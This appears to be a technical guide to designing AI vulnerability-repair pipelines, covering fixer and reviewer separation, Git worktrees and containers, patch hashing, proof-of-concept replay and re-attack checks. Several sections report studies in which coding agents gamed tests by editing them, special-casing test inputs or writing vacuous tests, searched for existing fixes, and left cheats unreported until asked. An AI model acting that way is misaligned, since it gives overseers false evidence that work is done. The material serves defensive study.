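A pipeline can give the reviewer a statement of what the code is meant to do without the fixer's account of it. For the shop, a maintainer could write that customers may download attachments only from their own orders. The reviewer then knows what to check without having read an argument for any particular patch. A threat model can do the same for a whole system. One team told Anthropic that 90 per cent of the model's findings were exploitable when it had a well-defined threat model. This anecdote is about finding faults rather than reviewing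 patches, but it suggests that models use such documents.

It matters who writes the specification. In the *patch* skill, the fixer writes the regression test and includes it in the diff. A fixer that misunderstood the finding would probably write a test in which a visitor who has not logged in asks for an attachment. This test would fail before the patch and pass after it, so it would appear to confirm the repair. Writing the test before the patch, as Anthropic's guide recommends, does not prevent this if the same agent writes both.

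Another agent or a person could write the test from the finding before the fixer starts. The test would log in as one customer, request another customer's attachment and check that the request is refused. The login patch would fail this test. Whoever writes the test would still have to read the finding, so a scanner's mistake or a planted instruction could affect the test too. A confirmed proof of concept is a safer starting point than the description because it records what the running program did.

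A reviewer can misjudge code even when the specification is correct. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined cases in which models had wrongly judged a function correct. In 37 per cent of them, the model had overlooked wrong behaviour, sometimes a missing check that the function's description required. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes the opposite error, systematic overcorrection, in which models comparing code with stated requirements find fault with code that meets them. A written requirement therefore helps most when someone also turns it into an automated test.

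### When the original session makes the repair

Anthropic's security guidance plugin for Claude Code separates the two roles less strictly. According to The Tech Outlook's *Claude Code Gets New Security Guidance Plugin to Identify and Fix Vulnerabilities* (2026), it became available in May 2026. It checks new code while Claude is still writing it, at three points:

- After each file edit, a program searches the new text for risky patterns, such as commands that execute arbitrary code. This step uses no model.
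- When Claude finishes a reply, a separate model call with a fresh context reviews the diff of everything that changed.
- When Claude commits or pushes code, another separate review also reads the surrounding files to decide whether a suspected fault is real.

The separate reviewers start from the diff and never get the writer's conversation. Their only task is to find problems. They send their findings back to the session that wrote the code, which can make the repair without having to work out the task and the code again.

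The plugin also leaves the repair to the agent that made the mistake. It cannot block an edit or a commit, and Anthropic warns that the reviewer may miss faults. The review after each reply can run up to three times in a row before control returns to the user, so a poor repair may be reviewed again. A false alarm can also do damage, because the findings reach the session as instructions and the agent may change working code to satisfy them. In the *patch* skill, by contrast, a mistaken rejection leaves the code unchanged, and a person can read the reasons.

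Teams can give the plugin's reviewers an independent specification by describing their threat model and rules in a file, which the reviewers read alongside Anthropic's own checklist. For the shop, one rule could be that the code must check who owns the order on every download. The file can only add checks, so an instruction to ignore a type of vulnerability has no effect.

Cyber Security News (2026) reports that in internal testing the plugin reduced security-related comments on pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) by 30 to 40 per cent. No outside party has confirmed the figure. It also covers the whole plugin, including the pattern search that needs no model, so it does not show how much of the reduction came from giving the reviewer a fresh context.

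## Separate working copies and separate permissions

A pipeline needs to give the fixer and the reviewer separate copies of the code and limit what each agent may do in its copy. If they share a folder, withholding the fixer's notes from the reviewer achieves little, because the reviewer could still read or run whatever the fixer left there, which may include notes, abandoned edits, extra packages and altered tests.

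### What a Git worktree separates

Coding tools such as Claude Code can make these copies with Git, the program most software projects use to record their versions. A Git repository holds a series of commits, each a snapshot of all the project's files. A worktree is an extra folder where someone can open one commit while other work continues in the main folder. In an example from Git's manual, a programmer partway through a large change makes an urgent repair in a temporary worktree, then deletes the worktree and returns to the unfinished files.

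Each worktree has its own files, its own record of which commit is open (called HEAD) and its own index, the list of file versions that will go into the next commit. Two fixers can therefore edit the same file at once without overwriting each other's work. Git also prevents users from opening one branch in two worktrees unless they force it. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* describes using worktrees so that one Claude Code session can build a feature while another fixes a bug.

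All worktrees of a repository share most of the rest, including branches, tags and, by default, settings, though a user can turn on separate settings for each worktree. According to Git's description of the repository layout, they also share the object store, which is the database of every commit and file version, and hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as before a commit.

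A worktree prevents accidental interference, but it is not a security boundary. It is an ordinary folder, and an agent that can run commands under the same user account can also write to the main folder or change the shared settings. A hook installed by the fixer could run when the reviewer uses Git in its own worktree.

The shared object store can also give the reviewer information it was not supposed to see. If the fixer commits its patch with a message arguing for it, the reviewer can find that message in the history. Deleting the fixer's branch does not remove the message immediately, because Git keeps the commits until a later clean-up. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects and found that nearly every model searched for the existing fix, some of them well outside the repository. The searches failed because Gui had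 removed the fix beforehand. These models were solving tasks rather than reviewing patches, but pipeline designers should not assume that an agent will ignore information it can reach.

### Clones, containers and virtual machines

Stronger forms of separation share less:

| Copy | What each agent has to itself | What the agents still share |
|---|---|---|
| Worktree | Files, index and open commit | History, branches, most settings, hooks, user account and machine |
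| Full clone | A complete repository | User account and machine |
| Container | Its own file system and, if the operator sets it up, its own network rules | The kernel, which is the core of the operating system |
| Virtual machine | Its own operating system, including the kernel | The physical machine and the software that runs the virtual machines |

A clone is a second repository with its own branches, settings and hooks. If the fixer and reviewer each get a clone of the original, the fixer's commits stay in the fixer's clone. Some ways of cloning weaken this separation. When both repositories are on one disk, Git normally saves space with hard links, two names for the same stored data. The `--no-hardlinks` option makes real copies instead. The `--shared` option, described in Git's manual as possibly dangerous, makes the clone borrow the original's object store. For security reasons, Git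 also refuses to use its shortcut for local clones when the original belongs to another user.

Even a complete clone does not stop a command from reading or changing files elsewhere on the machine. A container does stop it, unless the operator has given the container access to those files. Because containers share the host's kernel, a fault in the kernel can still let a program escape. A virtual machine prevents most such escapes but takes longer to start and uses more memory.

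Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026) uses containers with gVisor, a layer that handles most of a program's kernel requests instead of passing them to the host kernel. The part of the harness that runs the target program will not start outside this sandbox unless the user overrides the check. When one agent reports a crash, a second agent reproduces it in a fresh container, receiving only the proof of concept from the first. The same principle suits repair, where the reviewer would receive only the patch from the agent that wrote it.

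A worktree or clone may be enough for a reviewer that only reads code, but a reviewer that runs the patched program needs a container or a virtual machine because it is running code the fixer has just written.

### From the scratch copy to an approved patch

The following procedure works with any of these copies:

1. The pipeline records the full identifier of one commit, the base commit, and uses it in every later step. A branch name would not do, because a branch moves whenever someone adds a commit.
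2. The fixer edits a scratch copy of the base commit. It can install packages, add debugging output and try several repairs there.
3. When the fixer has stopped, the pipeline compares the scratch copy with the base commit and saves the difference as a patch file.
4. The pipeline makes a new copy of the base commit from the original repository and gives it to the reviewer.
5. It applies the patch file to this clean copy.
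6. It runs the project's existing tests in the clean copy, using the test files from the base commit, and then any new tests in the patch.
7. It stores the verdict with the base commit's identifier and a hash of the patch file, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents.

In Git, steps 3 to 5 and the hash take only a few commands:

```bash
# In the scratch copy, after the fixer has stopped
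git add --all
git diff --cached --binary "$BASE" > fix.patch
sha256sum fix.patch

# In the reviewer's clean copy
git checkout --detach "$BASE"
git apply fix.patch
```

Without `git add`, the comparison would omit new files. The first group of commands should run inside the fixer's sandbox because the fixer could have changed the settings that Git reads there. In *Truthgate*, an experiment on cheating by coding agents, Ghosh (2026) avoided this problem by copying the agent's files out after its container had stopped. Ghosh then ran the checks on that copy in new containers.

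The clean copy exposes fixes that depend on leftover files. Suppose the fixer repairs the shop's download function by calling a new helper file and saves the helper in a folder that the project tells Git to ignore. All tests pass in the scratch copy, but the program fails in the clean copy because the patch file does not contain the helper. The same happens if the fixer installed a package by hand without adding it to the project's list of dependencies. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents in training, found a related problem, with agents writing code that works only with particular local paths. Putting the clean copy in a different folder can reveal such code.

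A clean copy alone does not protect the tests, because the patch may change them. The procedure therefore runs the base commit's test files before it uses anything the fixer added. Sometimes a correct fix has to change an existing test, for example when the test required the unsafe behaviour. The first run then fails, and the reviewer has to judge the test change separately.

The hash prevents someone from approving one version and applying another. Before anyone applies the patch, a program calculates the hash again and compares it with the stored one. If the fixer has tidied a comment or a person has corrected a line since the approval, the hashes differ and the approval no longer counts. The record must also include the base commit, because the same patch can have different effects on different code, and it must be stored somewhere the fixer cannot write. Ghosh signed each verdict together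 with hashes of the files behind it, so that anyone with the evidence could recalculate the verdict. All 1,275 verdicts from the main study came out the same when recalculated. A patch whose hash matches is unchanged but may still be incorrect.

Using one base commit also ensures that the fixer and reviewer look at the same code. The project's main branch may still change while they work. Git checks only the lines around each change, so it can often apply the patch even if a colleague has altered a function elsewhere that the fix relies on. If the branch has changed, the pipeline should repeat steps 4 to 7 with the new commit.

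Anthropic builds some of these safeguards into the Claude Security plugin. Each scan report records the scanned commit and whether there were uncommitted changes. The plugin drafts patches only against committed code. If the code behind a finding has changed since the scan, the plugin skips that finding and offers a new scan.

### How often coding agents alter or special-case tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat to pass tests. They took programming tasks with written requirements and changed the tests to contradict them. In one version, one expected value was wrong, so a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In the other, two tests required different results for the same input. No program that met the written requirements could pass, so any agent that passed had cheated. The agents were told not to modify the tests and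 to stop and report any that were flawed.

On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 still passed 76 per cent of those with one wrong value and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. On short, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9 per cent of the tasks with one wrong value. To pass the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 also wrote code that recognised a test's input and returned the expected answer, or changed how the program compares values.

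Zhong and colleagues then restored the original test files before scoring, which made them effectively read-only. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that usually cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop special-casing. Hiding the tests completely brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

A year later, Ghosh ran newer models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7 per cent), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. The setup allowed them to modify tests, but no cheating run left an edited test behind, and every cheat was a special case in the program itself. This may reflect the simpler tasks as much as the newer models, since Zhong and colleagues had seen most of the test editing on SWE-bench. Clean test files would have stopped none of these cheats, which matters for a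 repair pipeline because a fixer could cheat the same way, by rejecting only the exact file name used in a proof of concept.

These rates don't predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because the benchmark gives them no honest way to pass. *EvilGenie* (2025), another test of cheating by coding agents, found far less test editing. It also notes that in many of the ImpossibleBench cases the agent was correcting a wrong test, which broke the rules but is arguably desirable. Some of the altered test files were also broken, for instance because they would not compile, so *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests.

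*TensorBench* (2026) is closer to normal development. Agents added features to a software framework and wrote tests for them, and AI judges looked for attempts to pass without doing the work. They found such attempts in at most 1.5 per cent of runs for five of the seven agents, but in 17.0 per cent for Qwen3 and 5.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1. The main problem was vacuous tests, which pass without checking the new feature. Running each new test on the unpatched code, where it should fail, would catch many of these. Restoring the old test files would not catch them, because they are new.

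Special-casing is harder to detect automatically. *EPISTEME* (2026), which also used the ImpossibleBench tasks, argues that a program can check for both altered tests and code tailored to a faulty test without an AI judge. But Ghosh's fixed rules caught only 27 of 55 cheats, partly because some special cases did not contain the test's values in recognisable form. An AI judge caught all 55 and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. In the earlier study, AI monitors detected 86 to 89 per cent of cheats on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench, where changes often span several files. A reviewer that reads the patch can therefore catch special cases that the test run misses, but it may overlook some in large patches.

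A team can also withhold some tests from the fixer and compare its pass rates on the visible and held-out tests. *SpecBench* (2026) uses the gap between the two rates to measure cheating, and found agents that had stored the answers to the visible tests in lookup tables. Held-out tests don't catch every wrong fix either, since *EvilGenie* found incorrect solutions that passed them.

Changes to the fixer's instructions can reduce cheating before any review. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks without a warning, 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the session, and 1 when told not to special-case tests. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option to stop and call for a person, which cut GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 per cent but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Asking the fixer for a final report also helps. Sonnet and Opus never mentioned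 their special cases unasked, but in every cheating run in Ghosh's main study, the model admitted the special case when asked what it had changed. The pipeline can pass this report to the person who decides, as the *patch* skill does with the fixer's notes.

### Tool permissions by role

Separate copies work best when each agent also has only the tools it needs. The analysis on nikiforovall lists the tools that the Claude Security plugin gives to its main roles:

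| Role | Task | Tools besides reading and searching files |
|---|---|---|
| Cartographer | Divides the code into areas to scan | None |
| Researcher | Looks for vulnerabilities | Running commands |
| Patch generator | Writes the fix | Editing and creating files, only in a throwaway clone |
| Patch verifier | Reviews the fix | Running commands |

Every agent except the cartographer can delegate searches to a read-only helper agent, so a patch generator's helper cannot edit, even though the patch generator can.

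The patch verifier has no editing tool, but it can run commands that overwrite a file or restore an old version. A test suite may write files too, and it runs the fixer's new code with whatever access the reviewer has. The plugin's researcher is in a similar position. It can run commands but must not build or run the project, and according to its prompt, nothing will block it from breaking this rule.

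A pipeline can use the operating system to enforce limits that a tool list cannot, such as making the source files read-only inside the reviewer's container and providing a separate temporary folder for test output. It can also take the final patch from the stored file instead of the reviewer's folder, so that none of the reviewer's changes end up in the patch. The reviewer could still change its own copy and report test results that the real patch would not produce, so a program that neither agent can access should run the decisive tests.

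Some designs give the reviewer no command line. Anthropic's `/security-review` command tells the agents that judge its findings to read the code and not run anything. According to nikiforovall, an agent that could run commands would try to reproduce each fault and use up its time and context.

In the static mode of the *patch* skill, the fixer has no scratch copy either. It returns the patch as text, and the main session saves it in an output folder. Anthropic deliberately left out any option to apply patches, so an instruction planted in the code cannot trigger it. This leaves few ways to tamper with files, but Anthropic considers the skill safe without a sandbox only if the user approves each use of a tool.

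### Missing files and old starting points

A clean copy often fails to run at first because it contains only the files that Git tracks, which usually exclude installed packages, build results and local settings, such as a `.env` file with passwords and addresses. Anthropic therefore advises users to set up each new worktree as they would a fresh checkout. If the pipeline skips this setup, every test may fail and the reviewer may reject a good patch.

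Claude Code can copy ignored files into new worktrees if the user lists them in a file called `.worktreeinclude`. Cline, another coding agent, has the same feature, and its documentation's examples include installed packages and build caches. Copying saves time, but it can bring back leftovers that the clean copy was meant to exclude, such as an old build cache that might contain results from code that has since changed. It is safer for a reviewer to install packages from the project's own list and create settings with test passwords. Using test passwords also keeps real ones away from an agent that reads untrusted code.

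The new copy may also start from the wrong commit. Git's own command starts from the commit that is currently open unless the user names another. According to *Worktree Isolation*, a guide to this feature of Claude Code, the tool starts a helper agent's worktree from the default branch on the project's server, as last recorded on the user's machine. A setting makes it start from the local commit instead. Either way, the worktree omits uncommitted changes, and with the default setting it also omits commits the user has not uploaded.

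A reviewer in such a worktree could examine code that does not contain the fix, or test a patch against an outdated version. The pipeline can avoid both errors by naming the base commit when it creates the copy and verifying the checked-out commit before the reviewer starts. Projects with submodules (repositories embedded in the main one) need a full clone because Git's support for submodules in worktrees is incomplete.

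## Checking the fix again from scratch

With a clean copy of the patched code, a pipeline can run the program to see whether the fault is gone. In the automated half of Anthropic's reference harness, a grader agent makes four checks on each patch. The patched code must build, the original proof of concept must stop working, the existing tests must pass, and a new agent must fail to find a way around the fix. Anthropic's guide lists the checks in this order, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

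The harness looks for memory faults in C and C++ programs, and a small one shows what each check can do. A parser copies a message into a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory with room for 64 bytes:

```c
int parse_message(const uint8_t *data, size_t len)
{
    uint8_t buf[64];
    memcpy(buf, data, len);
    return handle(buf, len);
}
```

Messages of up to 64 bytes are valid. The parser never compares the length with the size of the buffer, so a longer message overwrites whatever lies next to the buffer in memory. That can crash the program or help an attacker take control of it. The proof of concept is a message of 200 bytes, and the obvious repair is to refuse long messages before the copy:

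```diff
     uint8_t buf[64];
+    if (len > LIMIT)
+        return -1;
     memcpy(buf, data, len);
```

The result depends on the limit the fixer chooses. The table is for a project whose own tests send only short messages, of 10 and 40 bytes.

| Limit | Builds | 200-byte message | Existing tests | New attack | Real state of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail, at 100 bytes | Still vulnerable |
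| 64 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Correct |
| 63 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Safe, but refuses valid 64-byte messages |

### Building the patched code

A successful build shows that the patch is valid code and that every function it calls exists and receives the right kind of data, but not that the limit is right. In languages such as Python, which have no compiler to find a misspelt function name, starting the program successfully proves less than a build would. Anthropic's guide also includes the patch's new tests in this first check. If the fixer wrote those tests, a pass shows only that the patch does what the fixer intended.

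A failed build has to stop the later checks. Otherwise the pipeline might send the 200-byte message to a program that never started, detect no crash and record a success. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that guards against this by recording one of three outcomes for a proof of concept: it reproduces the fault, the program blocks it, or the run is inconclusive. Timeouts, failed builds and missing files make a run inconclusive, and the system never counts an inconclusive run in the patch's favour.

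### Replaying the proof of concept

The grader next sends the 200-byte message to the patched program. The harness builds its targets with AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a C or C++ program and stops it when it accesses memory outside the permitted area. If AddressSanitizer still stops the program, the patch is ineffective and nobody needs to read it. A penetration tester told Anthropic that generated patches varied in quality at first, but improved sharply once the harness made the model replay the proof of concept against the patched code.

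A blocked attack is good evidence only if the same attack works on the unpatched program in the same environment. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a third run. The attack must work on the original program, fail after the patch and work again once the patch is removed. The last run makes it unlikely that something else, such as a changed setting, stopped the attack. All 23 patches in a small trial passed. But the agent recorded these results itself and the researchers did not repeat the runs, so the trial still depended on the agent's record being accurate.

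Faults that depend on timing need several replays. The harness accepts a crash as a finding only if the input causes it three times out of three. A fault that appears in 80 per cent of runs would pass that test about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A single replay would then miss it one time in five, even on unpatched code.

A proof of concept can also stop working for the wrong reason. *PoCo* (2025), a study of agents that write exploits for blockchain programs, describes an attack that needs two steps. If the proof of concept performs only the first step, a patch that removes that step will block the proof of concept, even though it never reached the fault. A pipeline should therefore confirm what a proof of concept demonstrates before using it to judge patches.

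Even a sound proof of concept tests only one input. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 combinations of agent and model on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. On average, 83.1 per cent of the patches stopped the original input from triggering the vulnerability, but only 45.3 per cent of the tasks passed the full set of security and behaviour checks. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, did best, with 97.2 and 59.2 per cent respectively. Replaying only the original input also ranked the agents badly, placing one combination fourth when it came eighth in the full results.

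The gap is probably smaller for everyday bugs. Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose cause is away from where the program crashes, because agents tend to patch the crash site. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original input but failed another check, 41 patched the crash site with a guard that other inputs could get past.

One of their examples, from an older benchmark, concerns mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes failed to pack a function's arguments into a list, and the part that runs the compiled program then read past the end of a block of memory. The developers corrected the compiler. An agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, which stopped the proof of concept. Similar code elsewhere could still crash, and some programs would silently run with the wrong arguments. AddressSanitizer cannot report those wrong results,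 because no memory error occurs.

### Running the existing tests

The project's tests show whether the patch has broken any behaviour that they cover. They are the main protection against a fixer that stops an attack by removing the targeted feature. In one PatchBench task, an agent prevented a memory overflow in nDPI, a library that identifies types of network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections. Replaying the attack would not reveal the missing feature, since the dangerous code no longer runs, but a test of that feature could.

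Some tests fail even before the patch is applied, so P2Patch also runs the suite on the original code and counts a failure against the patch only if the comparison shows the patch caused it.

The parser's tests pass whether the limit is 63, 64 or 128 bytes, because none of the test messages is longer than 40 bytes. Two more tests would distinguish these limits. One checks that the parser accepts a 64-byte message, and the other checks that it rejects a 65-byte message. A limit of 63 would fail the first test, and a limit of 128 would fail the second.

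A fixer can easily choose the wrong limit of 63. An example from Meta (2025) repairs an overflow in an 8-byte text buffer by copying at most seven characters, which is correct because text in C ends with a zero byte. The parser's messages are raw bytes with no such ending, so reserving a byte here would lose one byte of valid data. Writing `len >= 64` instead of `len > 64` has the same effect.

A pipeline can find some of these errors without knowing in advance where the boundary lies. Shen and colleagues generated many harmless inputs and compared each patched program's output with that of a correctly repaired version. Without this comparison, the average share of tasks counted as solved would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. They read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check, and none had fixed the vulnerability.

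A team repairing a new fault has no correct version to compare its patched program with. It can compare the patched program with the unpatched one instead, though some differences in output may be intended. For the parser, a generated message of 64 bytes would reveal the limit of 63, because the unpatched program accepts it and the patched one doesn't.

### Attacking the patched program

The fourth check is a re-attack, in which a new agent tries to trigger the same fault in the patched code. If the patched parser has a limit of 128, the agent can see that this exceeds the buffer size and send 100 bytes. The program accepts the message, writes 36 bytes past the end of the buffer and stops with a memory error. With a limit of 64 or 63, no message overflows the buffer, so the agent finds nothing.

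People also leave gaps like this. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe a fault in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. The fault let a file in an archive land outside the intended folder, and it closely resembles the path traversal in the shop's download function. A 2016 fix worked out each file's full path and checked that it began with the target folder's path. But if the target is `/tmp/x/target`, a file in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` passes the check, because its path begins with the same characters. More than nine years later, the developers changed the comparison to include the separator after the folder's name.

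The researchers ran P2Patch on 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ projects to measure how often agents leave such gaps. One agent writes a proof of concept, and a second writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then attacks the patched program. If the attack succeeds, P2Patch adds it to a permanent list of attacks that the final patch must block, and the second agent tries again, for up to four rounds.

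In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacker got past a patch that had already blocked the first proof of concept. It found 68 bypasses in all. Later patches were no safer. The attacker succeeded in 41 per cent of first rounds, 37 per cent of second, 53 per cent of third and 50 per cent of fourth, although only 15 runs reached the third round and eight the fourth.

These runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, for both roles. With three other models, between 31 and 47 per cent of runs had a bypass. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the system confirmed that each new attack worked but did not check how much it differed from earlier ones.

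Re-attack also improved the final patches. The researchers wrote further attacks by hand and hid them from both agents. With re-attack, the average share of these attacks that the patches blocked rose from 80.9 to 84.7 per cent among those the official fix stops, and from 47.1 to 62.5 per cent among those it leaves open. No vulnerability had a worse result after re-attack. The complete procedure cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt to write a patch from the written finding.

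A failed attack shows only that one agent did not find a bypass within its budget. In one run, the first proof of concept led the fixer to close only one route for writing files outside a folder. The attacker found no other route, but a fixer given only the written finding had closed more of them. An attacker that runs on the same model as the fixer may also miss the same flaws.

Both agents need limits on what they can change. An attacker that can edit the program could create the weakness it then reports, and a fixer that can edit the proofs of concept could make them harmless. P2Patch saves copies of the files before each agent starts, then undoes any changes the agent made to files outside its role.

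After the re-attack, Anthropic's guide recommends simplifying patches that change too much. Simplifying a patch changes its code, so the pipeline should run all four checks on it again. In the parser, replacing a correct comparison with a neater one could easily move the limit by a byte.

### 1Password's test of 6,480 patches

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) shows how much work these checks may have to do. The company, which makes a password manager, asked two models to repair six recently disclosed vulnerabilities:

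- "Copy Fail", a fault in Linux that lets a user gain greater privileges
- faults that let an attacker run code on the message server ActiveMQ and the mail server Exim
- a similar fault in Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications
- another in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI tool
- a memory fault in Chrome's access to files on macOS

1Password chose recent cases so that the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training. A full fix for each case requires changes in several files, functions or code paths.

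The models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each vulnerability, the researchers used nine prompts and three configurations of the environment, and made 20 attempts with every combination. That gives 540 attempts per model and vulnerability, or 6,480 altogether. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the existing fix, and classified the other 6,080:

| Result | Share of patches |
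|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and left other behaviour intact | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67 per cent of the patches to be clean fixes. Some patches in the second group changed how the program reads expressions, refused valid inputs, or replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones. The parser with a limit of 63 would belong in this group.

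When the prompt contained only correct, carefully checked information about the cause and the repair, 31 per cent of patches were clean fixes. When it contained a deliberately wrong cause or direction for the repair, the share fell to 15 per cent. A mistake in the finding can therefore ruin the patch before anyone reviews it, but even with correct guidance, more than two thirds of attempts did not produce a clean fix.

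Some of the apparent successes were fragile too. In more than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability, with or without side effects, the model had blocked access to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, for example, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions and can run code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input, but a sound repair would replace the component with a restricted one. Such patches could still count as fixes because the paper's definition, as quoted by CyberScoop, requires a patch to close all known exploit paths, and an attacker may find an unknown one.

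The averages are weak evidence of how often models repair ordinary faults. The thousands of attempts covered only six vulnerabilities, which 1Password chose for their difficulty, and the success rate varied considerably among them. The averages also depend on how many prompts were misleading. According to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, the study did not aim to compare the two models.

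CyberScoop reports a success rate of 47 per cent, but 1Password now gives 26.0 per cent. The company updated the paper in October 2026, which may explain the difference. CyberScoop's figure is also close to 46.1 per cent, the total for both groups of patches that fixed the vulnerability.

After publication, critics argued that the test conditions had held the models back. 1Password had used default tool settings, a cost limit and sometimes false information to imitate developers' working conditions. It now accepts that these constraints may have limited the results. The cost limit may matter less than the others. When Shen and colleagues raised the maximum budget per task from $5 to $25, Codex's share of solved tasks rose only from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent, although they tested different vulnerabilities and used different tools.

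Anthropic responded to the study by saying that checks on patches should rely on running the code rather than inspecting it, with experts as the final reviewers. Anthropic makes one of the models, so it has an interest in attributing the problem to verification. The study does not show how many of the bad patches a replay, a test suite or a re-attack would have stopped. 1Password has published all 6,480 patches, so other researchers can test this.

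### Reading the patch or running it

Running a program gives firm evidence about the inputs tried. Reading the code can cover untried inputs, but the reader may be wrong. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert reading as usually reliable but too slow for today's backlogs. It also notes that a patch can pass replays, tests and fuzzing (trying large numbers of automatically altered inputs) while the fault stays reachable by another path.

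In several studies, people read patches that had already passed automated checks. Shen and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the passing patches from Codex and another agent, Atlantis, left part of the cause unrepaired. For *DynaFix* (2025), which concerns ordinary bugs, two authors read every patch that passed the tests, because incomplete test suites can let wrong patches through.

P2Patch's results suggest that a final human review is more useful for some fixing models than for others. Two people read each patch that had passed the automated checks, without knowing which model had written it. They looked for unintended changes in behaviour, weaker security logic, altered build settings and tampering with tests. They rejected one of 99 patches by Claude Haiku 4.5, but 26 of 92 by GPT-5.6 Luna. A pipeline that relied on execution alone would have accepted all 27 rejected patches.

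These results concern human readers. Cuadron and Gupta's experiment suggests that an AI reviewer may not do as well, but one that can run the program at least has some results that don't depend on its own judgement.

In Anthropic's *patch* skill, patches that go through the four checks skip the independent reviewer. A parser patch with a limit of 63 would therefore pass, and a person would have to notice the mistake. A team could address this by running the four checks, then giving the diff to a reviewer in a fresh context and asking explicitly whether valid inputs still work. This requires one extra model call for each patch that passes the checks.

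### When the program cannot run

A pipeline often cannot run all four checks. A scanner that only reads code may report a fault without a proof of concept. The program may need a cloud service, a large database or special hardware that the team cannot copy into a sandbox. Some faults never cause a crash, so the team must first define what a successful attack looks like. For the shop whose customers can read each other's attachments, success could be a response that contains another customer's file.

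*Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), a study of tools that adapt a security fix to another version of a program, gives a rough idea of how often these conditions fail. The researchers began with 179 cases in which the known fix had changed a test-related file. Only 45 had a program they could build, a test they could run, a working proof of concept, and a known fix that passed both the test and the proof of concept. Old versions are often hard to build, so a team working on its own current code should meet these conditions more often.

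Sometimes the team can run part of the system. One team that scans open-source packages told Anthropic that it writes a small mock application around each package and attacks that. For the parser, a short program that calls the one function with messages of different lengths would be enough. It would test the copy, but it wouldn't show whether another part of the real system already refuses long messages.

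*SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, covers two ways to check a patch without running the program. The simpler one is to repeat the scan that found the fault. But if the scanner no longer reports the fault, that may be because the patch has changed the code into a form it doesn't recognise, not because the fault is fixed.

The other method turns the requirement into a logical formula and has a program called a solver look for values that break it. At the parser's copy, the length must not exceed 64. With a limit of 128, the solver looks for a length that satisfies

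length ≤ 128 and length > 64

and finds 65. With a limit of 64 or 63, no such number exists, which rules out an overflow at this copy for every possible length and not just for the lengths someone tried. The solver still accepts 63, because the formula contains no requirement to admit valid messages. The method also becomes much harder when the condition depends on many parts of a large program.

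If none of this is possible, the patch has been reviewed only by reading, and the record should make that clear. The *patch* skill labels these results "static_review_only", whether the reviewer accepted or rejected the patch. If the program for the four checks is missing, the skill must stop and tell the user instead of switching to reading, so that nobody mistakes an untested patch for one that has passed. Anthropic's guide advises teams without a sandbox to set aside more time for verification, since they cannot use a proof of concept to settle doubts about a finding.

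## How verdicts are combined and disagreements settled

Suppose the fixer in the parser example sets the limit at 63 bytes, and a reviewer objects that the patch refuses valid 64-byte messages. The fixer replies, wrongly, that the last byte must stay free for a terminating zero. The pipeline needs a rule for settling this disagreement. If the fixer's reply is enough to close the objection, the fixer can overrule the reviewer and approve its own patch.

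The fixer may answer a reviewer's objection, since reviewers make mistakes too, but a third role, the adjudicator, has to decide whether the answer is good.

### A program, another agent or a person

A program that applies a fixed rule always makes the same decision for the same verdicts, however persuasively they are argued, and the team can read and change the rule. But the program can't take the reasons behind a verdict into account. Anthropic's `/security-review` command, for example, drops every finding that a judging agent gives a confidence score below 8. nikiforovall points out that a finding with a score of 7 is dropped even if the judge called it a likely real fault.

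Another agent can read the reasons and look at the code. In the parser dispute, it could send a 64-byte message to the program before and after the patch and see that only the patched version rejects it. The risk is that the agent agrees with whatever it reads. Song describes an earlier pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director took turns, and the later agents, which could see the earlier conclusions, only confirmed them. The pilot was small and nobody has peer-reviewed it, but the same risk arises when a reviewer reads the fixer's explanation. An adjudicating agent should therefore start in a fresh context and settle factual disputes by running the code where it can.

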